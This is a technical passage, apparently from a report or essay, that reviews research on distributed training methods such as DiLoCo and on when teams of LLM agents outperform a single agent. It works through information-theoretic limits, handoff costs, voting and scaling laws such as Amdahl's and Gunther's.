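Suppose a weight in the shared model is 10, and four workers change it to 9.0, 9.4, 8.8 and 9.2. The differences are 1.0, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.8, with an average of 0.9. If the outer optimiser only subtracted this average, the new weight would be 9.1, the average of the workers' four values. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to the new one, so a shared weight moves faster if the workers keep changing it in the same direction.

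In data-parallel training, dividing the same batch of text among more workers gives the same result in principle. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) points out that the number of workers does affect the result in DiLoCo, because each worker trains independently between averages. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of many sizes with one, two, four and eight workers that averaged every 30 steps. The table shows the change in loss compared with data-parallel training, where negative numbers are improvements.

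| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Adding workers increases the loss, but by less in larger models. The single worker in the first column has no others to communicate with, so it did better than data-parallel training only because of the outer optimiser. Comparing several workers with one worker that uses the same optimiser is a fairer measure of the effect of division. By that measure, eight workers increased the loss by 1.5 percent at 2.4 billion parameters, and four increased it by 0.5 percent at 10 billion.

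These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly as models grow. According to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data-parallel results, a model about 11 percent smaller would have a loss 1.1 percent higher. They increased the amount of text in proportion to the model's size, so the smaller model would take about 20 percent less computation to train. Dividing the training among eight workers at 2.4 billion parameters therefore wastes about a fifth of the computation. With four workers and 10 billion parameters, it wastes about 6 percent.

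In return, the workers need far less bandwidth. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 10 billion parameters to find the bandwidth needed for the chips to spend at least half their time computing. Data-parallel training needed 105 gigabits per second, while averaging every 100 steps needed 1.4 and averaging every 300 steps needed 0.5. Longer intervals generally increased the loss, though less in larger models, but averaging after every step gave the worst loss of all the intervals they tried.

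### Delays, failures and compression

The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because all the workers send all their weights at once and then wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* describes a version in which the workers send fragments of the model at different times while training continues. This makes better use of the network, but by the time an average arrives, the workers have already updated their weights again.

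Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) compare ways of dealing with this delay in *LACCO*. The workers can apply the average from the previous round, but that correction is out of date. Each worker can instead replace its own share of the old average with its latest result, but then the workers apply different corrections and their copies of the model drift apart. LACCO keeps two versions of the model. While the workers train one version, the network averages the changes to the other, and then the versions swap roles. This method had a lower loss than the other two in tests with up to 16 workers, though the models had no more than half a billion parameters. It also still has to wait for every worker to finish its round.

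Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, remove that requirement. Their workers send fragments to a central program that waits briefly and then combines whatever has arrived, so one broken or slow worker doesn't stop the others. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters using different numbers of workers. The table shows scores averaged over several tests, after training without hardware failures. The last column comes from a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, or one failure roughly every 26 seconds.

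| Workers | Text score | Image score | Chip time spent on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (data-parallel) | 55.1 | 38.2 | 58% |
| 2 | 55.1 | 36.8 | 70% |
| 4 | 55.9 | 36.8 | 82% |
| 8 | 54.4 | 37.6 | 88% |
| 16 | 54.5 | 33.6 | 93% |

Differences of about a point may be due to chance, but the drop in the image score with 16 workers is larger. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and more training data to reduce this drop. With 50 times as much data, eight workers did slightly better than data-parallel training on both kinds of test. For hardware that fails this often, the extra useful time could easily outweigh a small loss in quality. Dividing the system helps here by containing failures, but the result doesn't show whether it also prevents disturbances from growing.

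They also tested how precisely the workers must report their changes. Using four bits per number instead of 16 increased the loss by only 0.09 percent. With two bits it rose by 32 percent, and with one bit it rose by 83 percent and the model scored zero on the image tests. One more cut in bandwidth could therefore remove most of the model's ability, even if the previous cut had little effect. Better compression might reduce the number of bits needed.

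In a test on real hardware, eight workers spread across the United States trained a model with 12 billion parameters. Training was about as fast as with all the workers in one data centre, whereas data-parallel training over the same distances was more than ten times slower. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning such training would normally reserve a faster network.

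DiLoCo is a favourable case for loose coupling. All the workers do the same job on different text and start each round from identical copies of the model, so they don't need to exchange descriptions of their work. They synchronise rarely, but each synchronisation has a large effect because the average overwrites every worker's copy. Agents that divide a task into different jobs have much less in common and may need to communicate more often, even though their messages are shorter.

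### Experts that communicate at every layer

Mixture-of-experts models are also divided systems, but their parts must communicate much more. When the experts are on different chips, the model must send each token's vector to the chosen experts and collect their results before the next layer can begin. Suppose a model has 60 expert layers, uses eight experts for each token, and represents each token with 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers. If every chosen expert is on another chip, each token causes about 126 million bits of traffic, although the token itself holds at most 16.6 bits. Developers reduce the traffic by placing some experts together and sending less precise numbers, but they can't postpone it for 100 steps the way DiLoCo does.

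Delay is an even greater obstacle. Each token needs 120 trips between chips, one after another. Within a data centre, at ten microseconds per trip, these take about a millisecond in total. If the experts were in distant cities and each trip took 30 milliseconds, one token would take 3.6 seconds, however much bandwidth the link had. Ringo's conjecture about the hemispheres also relies on delays adding up over successive trips.

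The two arrangements can be combined. Douillard and colleagues also trained mixture-of-experts models, giving each of eight workers a complete copy with all its experts. For a model that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token, the average text score was 67.9, compared with 68.4 for data-parallel training, and the average image score was 55.1, compared with 54.9. They found the similar scores somewhat surprising, because training has to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts, and each worker could balance only its own traffic. The experts within each copy still exchanged vectors at every expert layer, while the copies needed only occasional updates from one another.

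## When several agents do better than one

Agents that do different jobs, unlike DiLoCo's workers, get information about one another's work only through messages. A single agent has everything it has read and worked out in one context, which gives it an advantage that better messages can reduce but not reverse.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, derive the advantage from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the full context, and M a message that an agent writes from that context. Then

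I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Suppose one of eight equally likely suspects committed a theft. An agent reads a file that rules out six of them, which gives it two bits of information. The agent tells a second agent only that the thief is left-handed, which rules out four suspects and gives one bit. The first agent can name the thief half the time, and the second only a quarter of the time.

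The proof works for any message, because an agent with the full context could write the same message and then give the answer that the second agent would have given. Its best strategy therefore can't be worse than the second agent's.

No network of agents can outperform a single decision maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly, according to the dominance theorem in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), as summarised in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026). The theorem does not cover a network whose agents obtain new information, for example by opening a file that the single decision maker never sees.

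Ao and colleagues also divide the chance of a wrong decision into two parts: the minimum achievable with the available information, and the excess that comes from using that information badly. An agent that reviews a plan using the same reports can reduce only the excess, but consulting a new record can also reduce the minimum.

How much information a message loses depends on its content as well as its length. Ao and colleagues analyse one problem in which two specialists each know the one time slot when a provider is free, and a coordinator has to find out whether the slots match. Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each specialist may send one digit. If both send the first digit and the digits agree, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten further checks. If one sends the first digit and the other sends the last, only one slot remains possible, and two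 checks are enough.

### Tests with equal budgets

Many reported gains from multi-agent systems come from comparisons in which the team does more computation than the single agent. Tran and Kiela tried to remove this advantage by giving every system the same budget of thinking tokens, the text that a model produces while reasoning, before its final answer. They used models from three families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5) and two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose answers require several facts in combination. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team:

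- Sequential: a planner divides the question into ordered steps, one agent does each step and passes on its result, and another agent writes the final answer.
- Subtasks: a planner divides the question into independent parts, several agents solve them at the same time, and another agent combines the results.
- Roles: two agents try to answer the whole question, one collects facts, one looks for pitfalls, and another agent combines their work.
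- Debate: two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers, and a judge chooses between them.
- Ensemble: several agents answer separately and a judge picks the best answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and both sets of questions.

| System | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.6 |
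| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtasks | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.9 |
| Roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 42.0 |

With a budget of 100 tokens, no system has room for useful reasoning. With 500 or more, the single agent has the best average, but three of the teams come within a point of it at the largest budget. The budget is an upper limit, and these teams come that close by using more of it. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a 10,000-token limit, the single agent and the ensemble both answered 26.3 percent of the questions correctly, but the ensemble used about 5,600 tokens per question, more than four times the single agent's 1,300 or so.

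Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, is partly an exception. With a budget of 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, debate scored 47.0 percent and the single agent 41.9. Telling the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5. Gemini doesn't keep strictly to the requested budget, and by its reported counts the debaters used about three times as many thinking tokens as the single agent without that instruction, which may explain debate's higher score.

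Tran and Kiela also examined 1,175 MuSiQue questions that a single agent and a sequential team had both tried, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the single agent was right on 124 of them, and only the team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer had appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent in only nine of the 72. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find the answer and sometimes led it away from the question.

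The single agent lost its lead over the sequential team in some tests where Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3's reasoning text before the model wrote its answer. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led by 24.3 to 21.7 percent. With 70 percent replaced, the team led by 22.5 to 20.0. The team also led slightly when they masked 70 percent of the text, but the single agent stayed ahead when they deleted that much or inserted 30 irrelevant sentences. So misleading text hurt the single agent more than missing text did. But ordinary contexts do not contain 70 percent random words, and a developer cannot tell from these results how long an ordinary context can become before dividing the work is worthwhile.

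### The cost of a long context

The data-processing inequality limits what anyone could learn from a context, but a language model may learn less than that limit allows, and models often do worse when their contexts are long. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues in which 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of context as with a short one. A model may therefore do better with a summary, even though the summary contains less information than the full context.

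Anchan and Sen model this as two losses of accuracy. The attention tax is what a single agent loses as its context grows, compared with an agent that starts from a short summary. The handoff tax is what a team loses at each handoff because the summary leaves something out. They measure both as log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that a step succeeds. The log losses of successive steps add up, and for small risks log loss is almost the same as the probability of failure (a 1 percent risk is a log loss of 0.01005).

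Anchan and Sen give the example of an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds 400 tokens to the context, which raises the log loss of every later step by 0.002. A new agent that takes over has a short context, but it must read a 300-token summary, which adds 0.0015 to its log loss on each step. Each handoff also adds another 0.02. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers as plausible values and had not measured them.

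Suppose a different agent handles each transaction. At step t, the single agent has t − 1 earlier transactions in its context, so it pays 0.002(t − 1), while the new agent pays 0.0015 + 0.02. At step 5, for example, the single agent pays 0.008 and the new agent 0.0215. The single agent does better on each step up to the eleventh, and the new agents do better from the twelfth onwards. But the team has to make up for its early losses before it is ahead overall. For a ledger of L transactions, its total advantage is

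(L − 1)(0.001L − 0.0215)

This is positive only if L is greater than 21.5, so division starts to win at 22 transactions.

A handoff after every transaction is wasteful, though. If each agent handles m transactions, the attention tax averages about 0.001m per step and the handoff tax is 0.02/m per step. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at m² = 20, or m ≈ 4.47. With five transactions per agent, several agents do better than one on ledgers of eight or more transactions, instead of 22 or more. The table applies the same assumptions to a ledger of 100 transactions.

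| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (single agent) | 0 | 0.002% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% |
| 10 | 9 | 12% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 1 | 99 | 5% |

The best division is much more reliable than a single agent but still fails five times out of six. It also uses far fewer agents than the most extreme division, which does no better than five agents with 20 transactions each.

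If accuracy does not fall as the context grows, splitting the work has no benefit and each handoff only does harm. One agent is then best for a ledger of any length, which agrees with the theorems of Tran and Kiela and of Ao and colleagues. Both theorems assume an agent that uses a long context as effectively as a short one, so they don't contradict the claim that dividing the work can help a real model.

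Even a small attention tax can justify a handoff if it applies to enough steps. In an example from Anchan and Sen, a single agent's accuracy falls at first and then levels off, so the agent never loses as much accuracy on one step as a handoff would lose. Agents that do one step each therefore never beat the single agent, but agents that do two steps each spread the loss from each handoff over both steps and beat it on every task of 28 steps or more.

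### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the model with real ledgers, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The agents had to track a running balance through deposits, withdrawals, fees and holds. The single agent did the whole ledger in one conversation. In the team, each agent did five transactions and then wrote a handoff note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Some transactions released a hold or reversed a payment from three to twelve steps earlier and referred to the earlier transaction only by number, so an agent needed to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note.

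The single agent got 2.7 percent of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71 percent when it was above 36,000. Much of this rise must come from the task, not just the length. In an earlier trial with the same model, Anchan and Sen filled the context with irrelevant prose and asked short arithmetic questions. The error rate was about 6 percent without the prose and about the same with 63,000 tokens of context. But with the longest context, a quarter of the model's responses left out the answer line that the instructions required. Whether a long context is harmful therefore depends on what the model has to do with it and on what counts as a mistake.

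To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen had the model continue 100 other ledgers twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. It made errors on 5.2 percent of steps in the long conversation and 2.0 percent when it started from the note. The benefit of the shorter context masked the harm from the lost information. After correcting for context length, they estimated the handoff tax at 0.036, with a margin of error from below zero to 0.18.

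From these measurements they predicted that the team would start to do better at ten transactions, though resampling the data gave a range of 6 to 27. They compared the two systems on 100 ledgers of each length. The table shows how often each system got every step right, not counting fees. For the team, this also required every note to pass on the balance unchanged.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
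|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team won at every length, and all the predictions were within nine percentage points. It also won on the final balance, by 64 to 49 percent for the shortest ledgers and 10 to 0 percent for the longest.

The team also needed less computation on the longest ledgers. Both systems wrote about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent processed two million tokens of input, ten times as many as the team, because it reread its growing context at every step. Caching intermediate results reduces the computation needed for rereading, so the real saving is probably smaller. On ledgers with 20 transactions, the team wrote twice as much as the single agent, mostly in notes.

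Anchan and Sen left fees out of the main comparison because a fee is a percentage of the balance, so one wrong balance makes later fees wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. The team's error rate on fees rose from 7 percent in the first ten transactions to 72 percent after the fiftieth. When the balance was right, only 3 of 55 later fees were wrong. Giving an agent a new context protects it from the effects of a long history, but a mistake in the note it receives still carries over into its work.

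Anchan and Sen cite work by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, who found that mistakes already in a model's context make further mistakes more likely. This is closer to instability in the strict sense than a steady accumulation of independent errors is, because one disturbance increases the next. A handoff may interrupt the process by keeping most of the old mistakes out of the next agent's context.

This is one experiment, on one task with one small model. It confirms that dividing the work does better on long ledgers, but not that the advantage starts at the predicted ten transactions, because the shortest ledgers tested were twice that length. Anchan and Sen chose their method of analysis after all the runs were finished, although they calculated the predictions without using the team's results. The notes also suited the task unusually well, since each one listed the last twelve transactions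 and no transaction referred back further than that. In most work, nobody knows in advance which details a later step will need.

There is some evidence from a larger model on another task. Anchan and Sen report an audit by Prathyusha Jwalapuram and colleagues that includes questions about the transactions of several investors, set within long tables of prices. GPT-5 scored 57.0 with a system that samples several answers and takes the most common one, and 96.5 with a team an expert designed, which had separate agents for each investor. The expert's team cost only 16 percent more. Teams designed by software gained at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost. The expert's design barely helped GPT-4o, an older model, which went from 22.1 to 22.6. Shortening the context cannot help a model much if it usually fails even with a short one.

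### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme division so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually failed with more than five or six disks.

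Meyerson and colleagues had each agent work out a single move. The agent received the general strategy, the positions of all the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history, and it had to return the next move and the new positions. Several agents attempted each move, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. The next agents then started from that answer.

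To see why voting matters so much, suppose that each agent is right with probability p and that all the wrong agents give the same answer, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose agents make one error per thousand moves, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues observed. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million, which gives the whole run a 35 percent chance of success. A lead of three cuts it to about one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9 percent. The actual run, with OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini, completed the puzzle without an error.

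Each move took at least three calls to the model, for a total of more than 3.1 million. Longer tasks need only slightly more voting. At the same error rate, a lead of four votes would be enough for a billion moves, so the number of calls per move would rise by only a third. Each move has to wait for the one before it, but the votes for a single move can take place at the same time, so the elapsed time grows in proportion to the number of moves.

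Voting needs few samples here because the agents compare single moves. If each agent had to produce a long series of moves, the agents would seldom produce the same complete and correct series, and the system would have to sample far more answers. According to the formula Meyerson and colleagues derive, having each agent do 10,000 moves would make the run more than 10,000 times as expensive, even if long contexts did no harm. Agreeing on each move also limits the damage from a mistake to the piece of work in progress, as Hora's small assemblies do in Simon's parable.

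The formula assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent. In a trial of 10,000 moves, two separate attempts never failed on the same move, but in the full run a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that an agent that wrote more than about 700 tokens was wrong around a tenth of the time, so the system discarded very long answers and any in the wrong format. This made two agents less likely to be wrong about the same move, which matters because voting cannot correct an error that most agents share.

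The puzzle also made the handoffs almost perfect. The next agent needs only the positions of the disks and the last move, and the message contains both. Anchan and Sen point out that in a million-step task, the handoff tax has to be about a millionth or less. With the tax of 0.02 in their ledger example, the chance of success would be e^−20,000, however well the agents voted. Most real tasks have no description of the work so far that is both complete and compact.

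The agents also did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle, because Meyerson and colleagues gave them a strategy that an ordinary computer program can follow at almost no cost. The researchers chose the puzzle to study whether language models can carry out a very long plan without a mistake, and they showed that combining division with voting makes this possible. They leave open how many important problems have steps small enough for this method, and whether anyone could find those steps at a reasonable cost.

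### Clearing one agent's context

All the agents in the Towers of Hanoi run used the same model and the same strategy. We could just as well describe them as one agent that, after each move, remembers only the positions of the disks and the last move. If so, the benefit comes from the short contexts rather than from having several agents.

Anchan and Sen make this objection themselves. They mention context folding, a method by Weiwei Sun and colleagues in which a single agent removes completed work from its context and continues with what is left. In Anchan and Sen's model, such an agent is just as reliable as a team, because it avoids the same attention tax and incurs the handoff tax when it replaces the old text with a note to itself. A single agent that cleared its context after every five transactions would therefore also have a 16 percent chance of getting the 100-step ledger right.

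They did not run a context-clearing agent on the real ledgers, but there is good reason to expect the same result. A language model's output depends on its weights, its settings and the text in its context. If a new agent and an old one with a cleared context have the same model, settings, instructions and note, they will have the same chance of getting the next transaction right. The ledger experiment is therefore evidence for dividing a long context, but not for using several agents to do it.

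An agent that clears its context can also keep the old text in a file and look up a detail that its note left out. This would reduce the handoff tax but require extra reading, and it resembles the return to source records that Ao and colleagues study. A team could share such a file too.

Separate agents can still save time. Ten agents can finish ten independent branches of a task, each of equal length, in about a tenth of the time one agent would need to do them in turn, with roughly the same total computation. Agents in a team can also use different models or have access to different information. An agent with a new context may be better at finding a mistake than the agent that made it, though Anchan and Sen describe this as a plausible idea that nobody has properly tested. A single agent could try the same thing by clearing its context before checking its work.

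## Why each added part contributes less

Few tasks can be split entirely into independent parts that several agents can work on at once. Usually some steps have to wait for others, the agents have to keep each other informed, and agents with the same training make some of the same mistakes. These three problems all reduce the value of an extra agent, but they need different remedies.

### Work that cannot be divided

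Suppose that one agent needs 100 hours for a job, and that five of those hours go on planning and final assembly, which only one agent can do. Ten agents finish the other 95 hours of work in 9.5 hours, so the whole job takes them 14.5 hours. A hundred agents need 5.95 hours. No number of agents can finish in less than five hours, so the job can never go more than 20 times as fast. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law:

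speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the work must be done by a single agent, 100 agents are 16.8 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents are 19.6 times as fast.

Amdahl's law limits speed but not efficiency. The agents do 100 hours of work in total, however many there are, and a waiting agent uses almost no computation. Waiting matters if a developer has reserved a chip for every agent, because 100 chips would be idle more than 80 percent of the time.

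John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people often use extra computers to do larger jobs. If the job grows to 1,000 hours but planning and assembly still take only five hours, 100 agents are 67 times as fast as one. But some larger jobs also have more steps that must happen in order. In the Towers of Hanoi run, for example, extra agents could only vote on the current move.

Developers can sometimes make indivisible work divisible. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, describes one way in *Agent swarm model economics*. When a worker agent reports that a file has grown too large, the system blocks new changes while an outside agent splits the file into smaller modules. The pause delays work, but afterwards several agents can presumably edit the modules at once.

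### The cost of keeping everyone informed

Under Amdahl's law, an extra agent may be useless but never slows the others down. In the 1990s the performance analyst Neil Gunther added a term for the time that workers spend keeping up with each other's changes. His formula is the Universal Scalability Law:

speed-up = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The number a corresponds to s in Amdahl's law, and if b is zero the two formulas are the same. The number b represents the work of keeping one agent up to date with another. It multiplies N(N − 1) because each of the N agents has to stay up to date with N − 1 others.

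Let a be 0.05 and b be 0.0005 in the 100-hour job. Each added agent then adds three minutes, because all the others have to take account of its work, but it also saves time by taking a share of the 95 divisible hours. That saving shrinks as the team grows. The 44th agent saves slightly more than three minutes and the 45th slightly less, so the job is fastest with 44 agents. The last column of the table assumes that agents use computation while they take account of each other's work but not while they wait.

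| Agents | Speed-up under Amdahl's law | Speed-up with communication | Hours of computation with communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 105 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 119 |
| 44 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 195 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 595 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 6.5 | 2,090 |

A team of 100 is slower than a team of 20 and uses five times as much computation. The fastest team, with 44 agents, is still a poor choice unless time is very valuable, because it finishes 1.4 hours sooner than a team of 20 but uses 76 more hours of computation. These values of a and b are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure them for each kind of work.

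Reporting to one coordinator instead of to everybody greatly reduces the computation, but not the delay. If the coordinator spends three minutes on each of 100 reports, the reports add five hours to the job. Ten groups of ten, each with its own coordinator, would add only one hour. The group coordinators would spend half an hour reading their reports at the same time, and a chief coordinator would then spend another half-hour reading their ten summaries. The whole job would take about seven hours instead of almost eleven. This time saving is a reason to use loosely coupled modules, apart from any effect on stability. The calculation leaves out the overhead of handing off each summary and the loss of control that can come with extra levels of management.

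### Mistakes that agents share

Developers can also give several agents the same question and let them vote. If each agent answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is wrong 5.8 percent of the time, and a very large group is almost never wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

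Agents that use the same model do not make independent mistakes, because they may share a gap in their training or find the same misleading web page. Anchan and Sen cite Ladha's extension of Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes and use a simple version of the idea. In a share ρ of cases, a common cause makes all the agents vote the same way, so the group is exactly as reliable as one agent. In the rest, the votes are independent. The table compares ρ = 0 with ρ = 0.3.

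| Voters | Wrong answers, independent mistakes | Wrong answers, common cause in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 6% |

The error rate can't fall below ρ times the error rate of one agent, or 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent. Five agents achieve about 70 percent of the possible improvement. Beyond that, making the agents less alike helps more than adding agents, because halving ρ would lower the minimum to 3 percent.

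Anchan and Sen compare this minimum with the error rate of a single agent that has unlimited time to think. If the minimum for voting is 6 percent, an agent that can reduce its errors to 4 percent by thinking longer will be more accurate than any number of voters, but a large enough vote will be more accurate than an agent that can't get below 8 percent.

Gains also shrink when a developer can score every attempt and keep the best. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that 20 agents working separately achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain from about 100, depending on the task. Several teams working in parallel kept improving for longer as agents were added. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the teams' score by 1.27 percent and the separate agents' score by 0.64 percent.

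With 100 agents in total, teams of an intermediate size did better than 100 separate agents or one team of 100. This is some of the most direct support for the divided form, since the best arrangement had agents cooperating in several separate groups. In the same experiments, teams of ten agents using Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, overtook agents using OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. But the experimenters priced the small model by chip time and the OpenAI model by tokens. A price per token probably includes the seller's profit, so equal cost need not mean equal computation.

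### A test of 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to isolate the effect of how a team is organised by giving every system the same tools, instructions and budget. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the latest version under the title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five arrangements:

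- Single agent: one agent does everything.
- Independent: several agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Decentralised: all the agents exchange messages and debate until they agree.
- Centralised: an orchestrator hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other some messages.

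Four of the benchmarks used nine models and the other two used eight, for a total of 260 configurations. The best models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much two kinds of team changed it, as a percentage of that rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
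| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |

The changes ranged from +80.8 to −70.0 percent across all teams and benchmarks, averaging −0.3 percent. The financial tasks divide naturally, since one agent can read news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third examines its operations. The planning tasks have no such natural division; for example, a single agent crafted a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A centralised team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although looking up a recipe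 is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Amdahl's law alone would predict no gain from such a division, but the large losses come from using a fixed budget on unnecessary messages.

The next table shows overhead, which is the increase in turns (rounds of reasoning and response) compared with a single agent.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns | Overhead | Trace-level error amplification |
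|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

The hybrid team took six times as many turns as the single agent and was slightly less successful. Coordination failures, such as agents misreading a message or disagreeing about who should do what, were also most common in the hybrid team, at a rate of 12.4 percent compared with 1.8 percent for the centralised team.

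How much computation the teams used is less clear. Kim and colleagues report that all the arrangements had the same budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but also that the single agent had three times as many successes per thousand tokens as the centralised team. Since the two succeeded almost equally often, both statements can be true only if they are based on different token counts. The overhead figures are therefore safer to read as extra turns than as extra computation.

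The trace-level error amplification figure of 17.2 for independent teams estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, using records of what the agents wrote. It does not mean that these teams gave 17.2 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed more than half the time. When Kim and colleagues compared failed tasks instead, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Amplification did not predict success by itself after they accounted for the other measurements. The independent team was also a weak comparison, because its agents did not vote or check each other's work.

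### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. In the equation they fitted to their results, the main effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent. On the software repair and command-line benchmarks, this threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94 percent of cases.

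It is reasonable to expect a threshold, because a capable agent leaves fewer mistakes for other agents to correct, while messages use as many resources as before. But the statistical evidence for a threshold is weaker than it appears from the 94 percent figure. The six benchmarks differ in many ways besides difficulty, and the 0.236 term, which makes the benefit fall, is no longer significant in an analysis that accounts for these differences. Two results remain significant. Tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams, and arrangements that amplify errors more do relatively worse on these tasks. There are also exceptions, such as the decentralised teams that improved on the single agent's 62.9 percent on office tasks by 5.6 percent.

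The whole equation explains about 37 percent of the variation in results that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead and errors add very little. Using a different measure of ability raises the full equation's R² to 0.413. The equation is better at ranking the arrangements, and it identifies the best one for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for random choice. The journal version therefore presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement rather than a universal law.

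Even if the threshold stayed fixed, teams wouldn't become obsolete as models improve, because people would give the models harder tasks. A model that succeeds on 80 percent of today's tasks may succeed on only 20 percent of the harder ones.

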